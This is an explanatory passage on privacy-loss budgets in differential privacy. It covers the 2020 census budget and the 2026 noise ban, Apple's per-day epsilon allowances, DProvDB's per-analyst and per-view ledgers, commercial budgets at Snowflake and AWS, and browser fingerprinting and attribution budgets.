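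The objection is sound for the headline figure. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, published in 2023 by John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues, answered it with a narrower result. It reported that an attacker can verify, from published data alone, that the reconstruction is perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Those blocks include 3.4 million people who are easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity differs from the block's most common one. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Chance doesn't explain this, because guessing the block's most common answer would be wrong for every one of them. The result covers about 1% of the population, though, mostly minorities within their own neighbourhoods.

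Ruggles also made the opposite objection, that the final budget was too large. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he told reporters in June 2021, as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. At ε = 17.14, the odds between two versions of a person's record can in principle shift by a factor of about 28 million, so the guarantee for the whole record is very weak. The bound for a single fact in the record can be much tighter, as the block example shows.

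Users also disagreed about accuracy. The Bureau's main test required the share of an area's population in its largest racial or ethnic group to be within 5 percentage points of the 2010 figure in at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people. The final settings passed this test even for towns of 200 to 249 people. The Bureau also pointed out that the April settings changed county populations by about 5 people on average, while ordinary census mistakes left an uncertainty of about 960 people.

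Critics were more concerned with small areas and with errors that all go in the same direction. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Christopher Kenny and colleagues, 2021) found that the April data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed voting precincts. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the new system had substantially delayed releases, led to sizable cuts in the available data and impaired the quality of some of it. Alabama sued to stop the system, but the case was eventually dropped. States across the country drew their voting maps with the noisy data.

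### The 2026 ban on noise

The policy for 2030 no longer includes a privacy-loss budget. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, banned noise in all new statistical products. Under the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the preferred protection is coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages into ranges, and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. Published 2020 data will not change. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that the ban covers record swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for 2030 in mid-2027.

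A Commerce spokesperson said that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicted that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data, making it unusable for most mapmakers. Bureau officials have since conceded that they will be unable to publish some data, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

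Coarse figures can still be exact, so unless rounding hides the differences between totals, the Bureau will have to check its tables together for combinations that isolate a person, much as query auditors do. Because the order leaves the confidentiality law in force, the Bureau has to merge or withhold figures when it finds such a combination.

These arrangements may change again before 2030, since a new administration could revoke the order. A new charter in July 2026 made a political appointee co-chair of the committee that set the 2020 budget, according to TPM's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee*. In September the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restrictions on demographic questions, and leaked drafts described in TPM's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* would drop race and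 ethnicity from the 2030 census. That would prevent a reconstruction attack from revealing those answers, but it would also leave mapmakers and civil rights lawyers without the data.

### Apple's daily allowances

Apple wants to know, for example, which emoji are popular without learning which ones a particular person uses. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017) describes how a device turns an emoji into a row of 1,024 positions with a single mark in one of them. The device then flips each position, from marked to unmarked or the reverse, with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 4 that is about 12%, so a typical report contains around 120 false marks, and the true mark is missing one time in eight. The rows for two different emoji differ in at most two positions. Each of these can change the odds of a given report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change the odds by a factor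 of at most e^ε. Apple's servers add up reports from many devices and subtract the expected number of false marks.

When Apple announced its use of differential privacy in 2016, it did not publish its values of ε. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues recovered them in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by examining the program code on a Mac, watching it run and experimenting with it. They found the noise settings, the allowance for each kind of data and the schedule on which the computer sent reports.

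Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, which is fairly strict. But the computer could send several reports a day, and each kind of data had its own allowance. For the four kinds that Apple had first announced (emoji, new words, links into apps and search hints), the allowances added up to an ε of as much as 16 per day, and they reset every day.

Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in September 2017 that Apple disputed this way of counting because it added up different kinds of data as though they could all be traced to one user. Apple also stressed that users choose whether to take part. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* says that the reports carry no identifier, that Apple does not store the sender's internet address and that it deletes the data within three months.

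If Apple follows these rules, someone who later obtains the stored reports will have trouble combining those from one person. But devices add the noise themselves so that users don't have to rely on how Apple handles the data. Apple receives the reports over the internet and could link them if it changed its practice, as could someone who broke into its servers. The sum is therefore the right figure for protection against Apple itself.

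Apple now publishes its allowances in the *Overview*:

| Kind of data | ε |
|---|---|
| New words typed on the keyboard | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 |
| Search hints | 4 |
| Web domains that drain power or crash the Safari browser | 4 |
| Sites where users want videos to play automatically | 8 |
| Types of health data that users edit | 2 |
| Sum | 30 |

The *Overview* also limits each kind of report to one or two a day. The ε values add up to 30 a day if each covers all of a day's reports of that kind, and to more if each covers a single report. The document refers to operating systems from 2017, so current devices may use other values.

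### Adding up subjects and days

Separate allowances work well for a fact that affects only one kind of data, but many personal facts affect several. Suppose a querier thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a user has a certain illness. The health data alone (ε = 2) could raise that estimate to at most 0.7%, the emoji or web domains alone (ε = 4 each) to 5%, and the new words alone (ε = 8) to 75%. But someone who falls ill may well start tracking a new type of health data, visit different websites, type the name of a drug and choose other emoji. The four allowances then add up to ε = 18, which raises the ceiling above 99.99%. A real querier would probably learn much less, but the budget no longer prevents it from becoming almost certain.

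The census budgets add up in the same way. Whether a home is occupied is a fact about both the housing and the people who live there, so the Bureau counted the budgets for person and housing data towards one total.

Renewing the budget each day has an even larger effect. A limit of 16 a day permits a privacy loss of 5,840 over a year, and the limit of 4 a day for emoji alone permits 1,460. Advanced composition does not reduce these totals, because it helps only when the individual values are small.

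These sums are upper bounds, but repetition can seriously weaken privacy. Suppose a device answers the same yes-or-no question once a day by randomised response at ε = 1. Each answer is true with probability 73%, so a single answer leaves considerable doubt. If the device uses fresh noise each day, the majority answer after 31 days is right more than 99% of the time.

One remedy is to store the noisy answer and send it again whenever the question is repeated. Repeats then reveal nothing new unless the fact changes and the device has to draw a new answer. Google used this idea in RAPPOR, a system it introduced in 2014 to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. A long noisy answer that stays the same can identify the device, so RAPPOR adds another layer of noise to each transmission.

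The alternative is a total that doesn't renew. Tang and colleagues urged Apple to set a meaningful limit for the lifetime of a device as well as for each day. Such a limit would require much noisier reports. Under the composition rule of Whitehouse and colleagues, with δ = 10⁻⁶, a total of ε = 1 for a year allows about 0.01 for each day. A randomised answer at ε = 0.01 is true 50.25% of the time, and Apple would need reports from roughly 10,000 times as many users to measure a share as accurately as at ε = 1. A lifetime limit also means that Apple must eventually stop collecting from a device, even if its owner is willing to continue.

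A census has the same problem, though it comes only once a decade. A person's date of birth stays the same, so a new budget for each census adds to what the last one allowed to be revealed.

### Choosing a value of ε

The mathematics of differential privacy determines what follows from a given ε but not which ε to choose. The Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) describes a range from ε = 0, with perfect privacy and useless data, to infinity, with perfect accuracy and no privacy. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called the choice a social question in *Differential Privacy: A Survey of Results* (2008). She and her colleagues tended to think of values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases 0.7 or 1.1. The census and Apple both used far larger values.

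The Bureau started from the accuracy required by its redistricting test and searched, one geographic level at a time, for the smallest budget that would pass. This produced the April 2021 settings, which the Bureau then revised to meet the demands of other users. Apple describes a similar aim of keeping ε small while still collecting enough data to improve its products. This method ensures that the noise leaves usable data, but it sets no upper limit on ε, and every additional use of the data is a reason to raise it.

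In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Ian Schmutte (2019) propose raising ε until the benefit of slightly better statistics no longer exceeds the harm from slightly weaker privacy. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how much people value accuracy and privacy, for which surveys are a rough guide. The people who benefit from accurate data are also often not the ones whose records are easiest to reconstruct.

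A limit can also be set by deciding how much a querier may learn, as with the threshold on Bob's birthday. Suppose policy makers decide that a querier who starts with a 1% belief in some fact about a person should never get beyond 10%. The odds can then rise from 1 to 99 to at most 1 to 9, a factor of 11, so ε can be at most ln 11, or about 2.4. At the census value of 17.14, even a belief that started at 1 in 28 million could reach 50%. An advantage of this approach is that people without mathematical training can debate the percentages. However, the limit still depends on the starting belief. A limit of 2.4 on everything the census publishes about a person would also have made many of its detailed tables far noisier.

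The Commerce Department's order makes accurate information the primary objective and bans noise. NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office, calls the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail a policy choice. Setting ε at 19.61 was also a policy choice, but a published ε gives critics a number to dispute. Grouping ages into five-year bands also trades accuracy for privacy, without a comparable figure for how much privacy it provides.

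## DProvDB: separate limits for analysts and for views of the data

The Census Bureau published the same tables for everyone, but a database that answers questions on request can give some people more accurate answers than others. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LinkedIn, which sets different privacy budgets for its own analysts and for outside ones.

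A single budget for all analysts can't do this, and the first to ask can use it up. Separate budgets avoid that but are vulnerable to collusion, and they cause unnecessary privacy loss when two analysts ask for nearly the same thing. To deal with these problems, Zhang and He built DProvDB, a research system that sits between the analysts and an ordinary database.

### Views and the provenance table

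A view is a table of counts over chosen attributes. In a database of employees, a view over age and education has one cell for each combination, such as people in their thirties with a degree. The view includes combinations that nobody has, because leaving them out would reveal which cells are empty. DProvDB adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to every cell and answers questions from this noisy copy. To count everyone with a degree, it adds up the noisy counts of degree holders in all age groups.

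Once an analyst has a noisy copy, DProvDB can use it to answer any number of further questions without more privacy loss, since the analyst could have computed the same answers from the copy alone. The privacy loss rises only when the analyst needs a copy with less noise. Analysts can ask for a particular ε, or they can state the largest error they can accept and DProvDB finds the smallest ε that meets that limit. A total over ten cells has ten times the noise variance of a single cell, so it needs a more accurate copy for the same error limit.

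The ledger, called a provenance table, has a row for each analyst and a column for each view. Each cell holds the cumulative privacy loss of that view to that analyst. The administrator sets a limit for each row, each column and the whole table.

Suppose Ines works for the company and Otto is an outside researcher. View A counts employees by age and sick leave, and view B counts them by age and education. Ines already has a copy of view A at ε = 0.4.

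| | View A | View B | Row total | Row limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Otto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Column total | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Column limit | 0.7 | 1.0 | | Whole table: 1.2 |

In the simpler of DProvDB's two methods, every new copy has independent noise, and the ledger adds up all the ε values. Suppose four requests arrive, each for more accuracy than the analyst's existing copy can give. The table shows what each total would become if DProvDB answered.

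| Request | Row | Column | Whole table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Otto, view B, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 of 0.4 | 0.3 of 1.0 | 0.7 of 1.2 | Answered |
| 2. Otto, view A, ε = 0.2 | 0.5 of 0.4 | 0.6 of 0.7 | 0.9 of 1.2 | Refused: row limit |
| 3. Ines, view A, ε = 0.5 | 0.9 of 1.2 | 0.9 of 0.7 | 1.2 of 1.2 | Refused: column limit |
| 4. Ines, view B, ε = 0.6 | 1.0 of 1.2 | 0.9 of 1.0 | 1.3 of 1.2 | Refused: table limit |

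A row limit controls what one person can learn from all the data. With row limits alone, DProvDB would have answered requests 1 and 3, and the loss on the sick-leave view would have reached 0.9, above the administrator's maximum of 0.7. A column limit controls what everyone together can learn from one part of the data. With column limits alone, DProvDB would have answered requests 1, 2 and 4, leaving Otto with 0.5, more than his allowance, and bringing the total to 1.5.

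### Why the whole table needs a limit

The two column limits add up to 1.7. This sum matters because every employee is in both views, and both contain information about age. It would not matter if each view covered the employees of a different office, because each person would be in only one view, as with counties in the census. Together, the two views could shift the odds about one person by a factor of e^1.7, or about 5.5. The table limit of 1.2 reduces this to about 3.3. A querier who starts with a 50% belief could reach 85% with only the column limits, and 77% with the table limit.

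The same applies to views that have no attributes in common but cover the same people, as with Apple's separate kinds of data.

The administrator can also set every column limit equal to the table limit. The budget then goes to the views people query instead of sitting unused in unpopular ones. However, a single popular view can use up the whole budget.

### Deriving the weaker answer from the stronger

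Row limits hold only if analysts don't share their answers. Zhang and He assume that laws or regulations forbid sharing, but they also want to limit the damage if analysts share anyway. Suppose Ines receives a view at ε = 0.5 and Otto receives it at ε = 0.3, with independent noise. If they combine their answers, the basic composition rule gives a total privacy loss of up to ε = 0.8.

More accounts make this worse. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies language models that look up documents and proves that k colluding accounts are equivalent to one analyst with k times as many queries. Losses also add up when websites collude, and *Big Bird* (2025) shows that per-querier limits can fail there even without collusion.

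The effect is visible in a single cell. The standard formula for the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on a count is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At δ = 10⁻⁹, this gives a typical error of about 13 for Ines and 22 for Otto. If their noise is independent, they can take a weighted average of their answers and reduce the error to about 11. The exact loss for this pair is about 0.58, well below the 0.8 that plain addition gives. But ten analysts who each have a copy at ε = 0.5 could average their copies and reduce the error to about 4.

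DProvDB's other method, the additive Gaussian approach, prevents this by using the same noise twice. If the true count is 400, it works as follows:

1. DProvDB looks up the true count once and starts with the largest ε. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 13 and gives Ines, say, 409.
2. For Otto, it starts from 409 instead of 400. His answer needs a noise variance of 465.5, and Ines's noise already supplies 167.6, so DProvDB adds new noise with a variance of 297.9, or a standard deviation of about 17. Otto gets, say, 388.

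Variances of independent noise add up, so Otto's answer is exactly as noisy as ε = 0.3 requires. If he shows it to Ines, she learns nothing new about the employees, because 388 is her own 409 plus a random number. Their two answers therefore have a combined ε of 0.5, which is the lowest possible because Ines's answer alone has an ε of 0.5.

DProvDB applies this to requests that arrive over time by keeping a hidden master copy of each view and deriving every analyst's copy from it. Giving everyone the master copy would not increase the pooled loss, but Otto would then learn as much as Ines, which the administrator wanted to avoid.

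### Asking for more accuracy later

In Zhang and He's example, the second analyst, Otto, comes back and asks for ε = 0.7. The master copy is only at 0.5, so if Otto's row limit allows the request, DProvDB uses the missing 0.2 to make a fresh noisy copy from the real data. It then averages the two copies, giving more weight to the more accurate one. This average becomes the new master copy at 0.7, and DProvDB makes Otto's new copy from it.

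Otto now has copies at 0.3 and 0.7, but his ledger entry is 0.7 in total, because both copies derive from material that reveals at most 0.7. If Ines then asks for a copy at 0.6, her entry also rises to 0.7, because she could combine the new copy with her old one at 0.5. Exactly how much the two reveal together depends on how DProvDB derived each copy. Zhang and He found this too complicated to track, so they use the upper bound.

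Upgrading in steps also reduces accuracy. By the standard formula, the new master copy has a typical error of about 12, whereas a single copy made at 0.7 from the start would have had about 9. Zhang and He left this problem for future work, and *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution. It measures privacy loss with ρ, the parameter the Census Bureau used. For Gaussian noise, ρ is inversely proportional to the variance, so when two independent copies are combined, their ρ values add exactly. In the example, the system can average the old master copy with a fresh one that has an error of about 13. The result has an error of about 9, and the total privacy loss is the same as for a single release at 0.7. Analysts can make requests in any order, and for each new copy the system needs only the two saved copies closest to it in accuracy.

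Neither method works for every kind of noise. Computers can't draw continuous Gaussian noise exactly, and attackers can exploit the rounding, so some systems use whole-number noise. Wang and colleagues show that for the whole-number version of Gaussian noise, no extra noise can turn a more accurate answer into a correctly distributed, less accurate one. They give a method that works for another whole-number kind, two-sided geometric noise, which is also the most accurate choice for simple counts under pure differential privacy.

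Correlated noise changes how the ledger adds up. The loss for a column is now its largest entry instead of the sum, and the loss for the whole table is the sum of these largest entries. Rows still add up as before. Under these rules, DProvDB can answer three of the four earlier requests instead of one:

- Request 1 passes as before.
- Request 2 still fails, because it would take Otto to 0.5 and his limit is 0.4.
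- Request 3 raises Ines's entry for view A from 0.4 to 0.5, which is within all the limits.
- Request 4 raises the largest entry for view B from 0.3 to 0.6. The total for the table is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and Ines's row also comes to 1.1.

### Dividing the budget among analysts

The administrator gives each analyst a privilege level from 1 to 10. With independent noise, DProvDB divides the table limit in proportion to these levels. If the limit is 1.2, Ines at level 3 gets 0.9 and Otto at level 1 gets 0.3. With correlated noise, the analyst at the highest level, here Ines, can have the whole 1.2, and Otto gets a third of that, 0.4. These are the row limits in the example. New analysts can join later without reducing anyone's share.

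Zhang and He also consider cases in which only some analysts could collude. Limiting the number of colluders doesn't help in the worst case, because the analyst with the largest budget may be one of them. An administrator who is confident that two groups will never share answers could give each group the full table limit. If the groups do share answers, the pooled loss in the example could reach 2.4.

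### The evaluation

Zhang and He tested DProvDB on Adult, a dataset with demographic records of 45,224 people, and on TPC-H, one gigabyte of synthetic data. They compared it with a version of DProvDB that uses independent noise and with three other systems. Chorus, an existing query system, has a single overall budget and no stored views. ChorusP adds a provenance table to Chorus. The third system, a simulation of PrivateSQL, divides the budget among the views in advance and makes all the noisy copies at the start.

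In the main test, two analysts at levels 1 and 4 each had 4,000 random questions about ranges, such as the number of people between two ages. DProvDB outperformed the other systems, whether the analysts took turns or asked in random order. Chorus and ChorusP soon ran out of budget. With a total ε of 6.4, the PrivateSQL simulation did about as well as the independent-noise version. It answered few questions with smaller budgets, because no view had a large enough share of the budget to be accurate.

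The timing tests give exact numbers:

| System | Queries answered, Adult | Queries answered, TPC-H | Time per query, TPC-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| DProvDB, correlated noise | 294.5 | 86 | 3.5 ms |
| DProvDB, independent noise | 289.5 | 86 | 1.4 ms |
| PrivateSQL simulation | 295.8 | 86 | 1.9 ms |
| ChorusP | 212 | 62 | 121 ms |
| Chorus | 212 | 62 | 119 ms |

The times leave out about 20 seconds of preparation that the first three systems needed on TPC-H. In these tests, nearly all the advantage over Chorus came from storing noisy copies, and correlated noise added little. Correlated noise helps more as the number of analysts grows. With six analysts, DProvDB answered roughly two to four times as many questions with correlated noise as with independent noise. Part of that gain came from the higher row limits that correlated noise allows.

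Zhang and He also devised a fairness score. Each answered question gets a weight of 1/log₂(1/p + 1), where p is the analyst's privilege level, and the score is the average weight. The weight is 1 at level 1, about 1.7 at level 2 and about 3.1 at level 4. In their example, three analysts at these levels get 13 answers between them. A split of 10, 3 and 0 scores 1.16, and a split of 2, 4 and 7 scores 2.35. ChorusP scored significantly higher than Chorus, so the row limits kept the less privileged analyst from taking most of the budget. But a system that gave all 13 answers to the analyst at level 4 would score highest, so the score rewards giving privileged analysts priority more than dividing answers proportionally.

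Strict row limits also leave some of the budget unused when an analyst stops sending queries. Zhang and He therefore tried promising analysts more than their normal share, as an airline oversells seats, while the table limit still capped the total loss. With a total ε of 3.2, raising the row limits from 1.3 to 1.9 times their normal size increased the number of answers by more than 15% and lowered the fairness score by about 10%.

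### Budgets in commercial services

Snowflake, a cloud database company, lets data owners attach a privacy policy with an ε budget to a table or view. According to Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets*, the service adds up the loss separately for each account that uses the data. This is close to a row limit. Two accounts that pool their answers could together reach up to twice the loss allowed for either one. The owner can also set separate budgets for different roles within an organization. In Snowflake's tutorial *Getting started with differential privacy*, no privacy policy applies to the account administrator's role, which gets exact answers.

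AWS Clean Rooms, an Amazon service that lets companies analyze their data together, has a budget that works more like DProvDB's table limit. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* describes a single ε budget for all the protected tables in a collaboration, because the same user may appear in several of them. The budget can be increased at any time but can't be reduced once the analysis has started.

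In October 2025, AWS added a second control to Clean Rooms, data access budgets (AWS, 2025). Like a column limit, each budget applies to a single table, but it counts analyses instead of ε, so it is a rate limit or a lifetime cap on use. Owners can combine a renewable budget with a lifetime one, and the lower remaining amount applies. According to AWS's *AccessBudget*, use is unlimited unless the owner sets a budget.

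| Budget | Attached to | Counts | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and He: DProvDB | Each analyst, each view and the whole database | ε | No scheduled reset |
| Snowflake: privacy budget | A privacy policy, separately for each account | ε | Weekly by default; the owner can change the period or reset it by hand |
| AWS: differential privacy budget | All protected tables in a collaboration | ε | Monthly, if the owner chooses this |
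| AWS: data access budget | One table in a collaboration | Number of analyses | Daily, weekly, monthly or never; the owner can reset it at any time |

Snowflake justifies its weekly reset by the arrival of new data that analysts haven't learned anything about yet. But the reset also renews the budget for old records, to which that reasoning doesn't apply. AWS warns that its monthly renewal lets analysts learn "arbitrary amounts of information" about rows they query again after each reset, and advises against renewal in that case.

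The size of the budget matters as much as its scope. One sample command in Snowflake's documentation sets a total ε limit of 300, with at most 0.1 for each statistic, and leaves the weekly reset in place. If the losses add up, an analyst can get 3,000 statistics a week. The command is meant to show the syntax, not to recommend a value, but the service accepts it, and a total ε of 300 gives any one person practically no guarantee of privacy.

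## Browsers: what websites may learn about a device

Unlike a company that runs DProvDB or Snowflake, which decides who may submit queries, a web browser responds to queries from every site its user opens, and anyone can cheaply register domain names to create more sites. Two projects have tried to set information budgets under these conditions. Google's Privacy Budget would have limited what a site could learn about a user's device, but it never got past the proposal stage. Attribution, a standard that browser makers are still drafting, limits what sites can learn about the advertisements people saw before they bought something.

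### Fingerprints and surprisal

Websites can recognize a browser without storing anything on it. They read traits such as its language, screen size, operating system and fonts, and combine them into a fingerprint. Few people share the whole combination, even though many share each trait. A tracker whose code runs on many sites can use the fingerprint to follow a person across them.

The rarer a trait is, the more it reveals. If a share p of users have it, a site that observes it gains

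surprisal = −log₂ p bits

A trait shared by one user in eight gives 3 bits of identifying information, because 8 = 2³. Three independent traits of this kind give 9 bits and narrow the candidates to one user in 512. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person in eight billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

Researchers disagree about how much identifying information browsers reveal. Rescorla's *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (2021), a critique from Firefox maker Mozilla, puts the most conservative estimates at more than 10 bits and common ones at 18 to 20. It cites a sample of over two million users in which 33.6% had a unique fingerprint.

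Rescorla assumed 2³² internet users, or about 4.3 billion. If fingerprints were spread evenly, a site that collected 20 bits about a user could narrow them down only to a group of 4,096. To keep every user in a group of at least 256, the budget could be at most 24 bits. Real fingerprints are not spread evenly, so the same budget would leave some people in much smaller groups.

### Google's proposal

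Google argued for a budget because browsers had started to restrict cookies, the small files that sites store on a device to recognize it later, and some trackers had switched to fingerprinting, which users can neither see nor control. Google's *Privacy Budget* proposed to limit the total that a site could learn, so that it would not be enough to identify anyone. Sites could still choose which traits to read within the limit.

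The browser maker would first collect data from its users to estimate how much each trait reveals. The browser would then add up the bits that each site had read. Once a site went over the limit, the browser could replace the true answer with an error, a vague answer or a standard one. It could also stop the page from storing or sending data, so that nothing new the page learned could leave the device.

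Browsers send some traits with every request, such as their name and version. A browser can't detect whether a site reads these traits, so it would have to count them against the site's budget anyway. Google accepted that 3D games and video calls might never fit within a reasonable budget, and suggested letting users exempt them.

### What to charge for a trait

The simplest rule is to deduct a trait's entropy, which is its average surprisal over all users, from the budget. As with the earlier question "is it 417?", that average is far too low for rare values. If one user in 1,000 has changed a certain setting, the browser would deduct about 0.011 bits even when a site finds the changed setting and learns about 10 bits.

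The browser could instead base each deduction from the budget on how much the device's actual value reveals. The browser maker would then have to keep an up-to-date table of how common every value is. Unusual traits would also use up the budget sooner, so a site could work for people with ordinary computers and fail for people with unusual ones.

Correlated traits cause the opposite error, because surprisals add up only if the traits are independent. If the same eighth of users share a certain screen width and a certain screen height, the two together give 3 bits, not 6. Many other traits are correlated because they depend on the browser, operating system and hardware. Rescorla lists seven values that a site can get from an ordinary page request, and their entropies add up to 25.7 bits. That is more than common estimates for an entire fingerprint and above his 24-bit limit, so under simple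 addition a site would exceed its budget before requesting anything more.

An accurate budget would count only what each trait adds to what the site already knows. To calculate that, the browser would need to know how common every combination of traits is. Rescorla considered this impractical because the table of frequencies would be enormous and might contain sensitive information, and because browser makers would have to fingerprint their own users to build it. The budget also leaves out the user's internet address, which alone is enough to identify many people. Google planned to protect the address separately.

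### Broken pages and the scope of the budget

Sites read many of these traits for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a page to the screen. Chrome's usage statistics from the time showed frequencies of 65% for screen width, 48% for the list of plug-ins and 29% for the number of processor cores. A browser can't easily distinguish ordinary uses from tracking.

When the budget runs out, whatever the page requests next fails. If that is 3D graphics, the page may stop working. Scripts can load in a different order each time, so the same page might work on one visit and fail on the next. A site's owner might also break an old feature by adding a new script that runs before it and uses up the budget.

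The makers of Brave, another browser, had raised similar objections in 2019. In *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*, Snyder and Livshits argued that no way of assigning the budget would work. If each domain has its own budget, a tracker can register ten domains, embed them all in a page, collect a tenth of the fingerprint through each and combine the results. If everything on the page shares one budget, an embedded advertisement can use it up and break the page. According to Rescorla, Google intended to attach the budget to the visited site, which prevents the ten-domain trick but still lets embedded content use up the page's budget.

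The period before a budget resets is also hard to choose. A budget that resets every hour gives little protection, but a longer period can break websites. Suppose the budget allows a site one feature every three days. If the site replaces feature X with feature Y on Tuesday, it breaks for anyone who visits on both Monday and Tuesday, even though each version was within the limit.

A budget can even help trackers. Suppose a browser has 20 traits worth one bit each and blocks a tracker after it has read 10. On the first visit, the tracker reads 10 traits at random. On later visits it can read only those 10, so the pattern of successes and failures marks the browser much as a cookie would. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 traits out of 20, which gives the tracker about 17 bits on top of the 10 that the budget allowed. The tracker must be able to detect a failed read. A browser can prevent the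 tracker from following people between sites this way by keeping a separate record of its reads for each visited site, instead of one record for all sites.

### What became of Privacy Budget

Google told Digiday, a trade publication, that the plan was an early-stage proposal to solve a critical problem. Peter Snyder of Brave told Digiday that the plan was "kind of poisoning the space." Google's engineers had been citing the planned budget as a way to limit the fingerprinting that other new browser features could allow, including some for targeting advertisements.

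Google later said it would not enforce a budget before 2024, then dropped the idea. The project's page, also titled *Privacy Budget*, now has a note that the proposal is no longer active. A later report by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2024), shows that the regulator had referred to the proposal's "demise" as early as April 2024. Google gave up its wider plan to replace tracking cookies in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google Privacy Sandbox is no more* (2025).

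Chrome kept one of the features meant to work alongside the budget. It now sends less detail about itself with each request, and sites that want more have to ask for it. This lets the browser detect which sites ask, but no budget limits how much they can ask for. The CMA still found that the feature modestly improved privacy, and agreed with the UK's data protection regulator that it would have been more effective together with the other proposals.

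Rescorla's alternatives do not require a running record of what each site has learned: expose fewer traits in new features, gradually remove existing ones, and block sites that abuse them.

### Counting purchases without following people

Attribution concerns a much narrower question, which makes a budget easier to define. Advertisers want to know which ads lead to purchases. The ad usually appears on one site and the purchase takes place on another, so advertising companies have connected the two by tracking people across the web. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting a browser function that would count these cases without identifying anyone. It works as follows:

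1. A news site shows an ad for shoes and asks the browser to remember it. The browser stores this on the device.
2. The user later buys shoes, and the shop asks the browser for a report.
3. The browser looks for matching ads and writes the result into an encrypted report that the shop can't read. If it finds no match, it sends a report that looks the same but counts for nothing.
4. The shop collects reports from many customers and sends them to an aggregation service. The service adds them up, adds random noise and returns only the totals, such as the number of purchases that followed ads on each news site.

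In W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), two independent operators run the service that totals the reports, and the reports stay secret as long as one of the two is honest. The service adds noise once to each total, so unlike in Apple's system, the noise doesn't grow with the number of users.

The browser keeps the ledger on the device, with a separate budget for every site that asks for reports and for every week in which it stored ads. It deducts from these budgets according to what the device actually contributes, an approach called individual differential privacy. Suppose the shop requests a report at ε = 0.2, the purchase is worth $75 and the shop has set $150 as the maximum value. The browser deducts half of 0.2, or 0.1, for each week that contains a matching ad. It deducts nothing for weeks without one, so a customer who never saw the ad uses none of the shop's budget. This makes the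 budget last much longer than if every request counted in full.

When a week's budget runs out, the browser leaves that week's ads out of the report. It doesn't notify the site, because the remaining budget depends on which ads the user has seen.

The ledger is also a partial list of the sites a person has visited, so the browser has to delete those entries when the user clears their browsing history. But a site that had just used up its budget could then start again with a full one, so the draft requires the browser to stop giving the affected sites any information for the rest of that week.

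### Leakage outside a site's own budget

A budget for each site is meant to limit what that site learns. *Big Bird*, a 2026 paper from Columbia University, Mozilla and other institutions, proves that such a budget can fail to do this in two ways, even if sites don't share their results with each other.

One shop's measurements can affect the data that another shop later measures, and so pass on information about customers. Suppose ten shops each measure how well their ads did in the first week, and all stay within their information budgets. The shops with good results buy more ads in the second week, which changes what people see and where they buy. A hat shop then measures its own second-week sales. Those sales have been influenced by the other shops' results, each of which contains a little information about what any one customer did in the first week. The hat shop can therefore learn something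 about that customer's first week that was never counted against its own budget.

With n other sites, the hat shop's privacy loss can reach

ε + n · ε′

where ε is its budget and ε′ is some positive amount. The excess grows in proportion to the number of other sites. The proof constructs a worst case, which differential privacy has to cover, and does not estimate how much ordinary advertising leaks in this way. The amount is probably much smaller, since noise and the behaviour of many other people also affect which ads a shop buys. Earlier proofs had missed the problem because they modelled only one querier or, as in a previous paper by the same group, data that never changed.

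A limit shared by several sites can also leak information. Suppose ten shops have budgets of 1 each and a shared limit of 8. Each spends 0.5 on a first measurement, which uses 5 of the 8. A shop spends another 0.5 on a follow-up only if its first result was high. Six follow-ups use up the remaining 3. If an eleventh shop now asks a question at ε = 0.5 and gets no answer, it can infer, without spending any of its own budget, that at least six of the ten first results were high.

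Query auditors' refusals could leak information in a similar way. In the browser, the shop can't see a refusal directly, but the missing reports lower its totals. A shop that knows how many people saw its ads could notice the drop, though the noise makes this harder. The proof covers databases in general, so an analyst's limit in a system such as DProvDB also guarantees less than it appears to when a shared limit can run out.

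Budgets for single sites would be sound if every site used entirely separate data and no shared limit ever blocked a report. According to *Big Bird*, both conditions are almost certainly impossible to meet. Removing the shared limit would also remove the protection against sites that pool their results, and W3C points out that many can do so. Any site that knows a customer's email address or phone number can match that person's activity with another site's records.

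### One budget for the whole device

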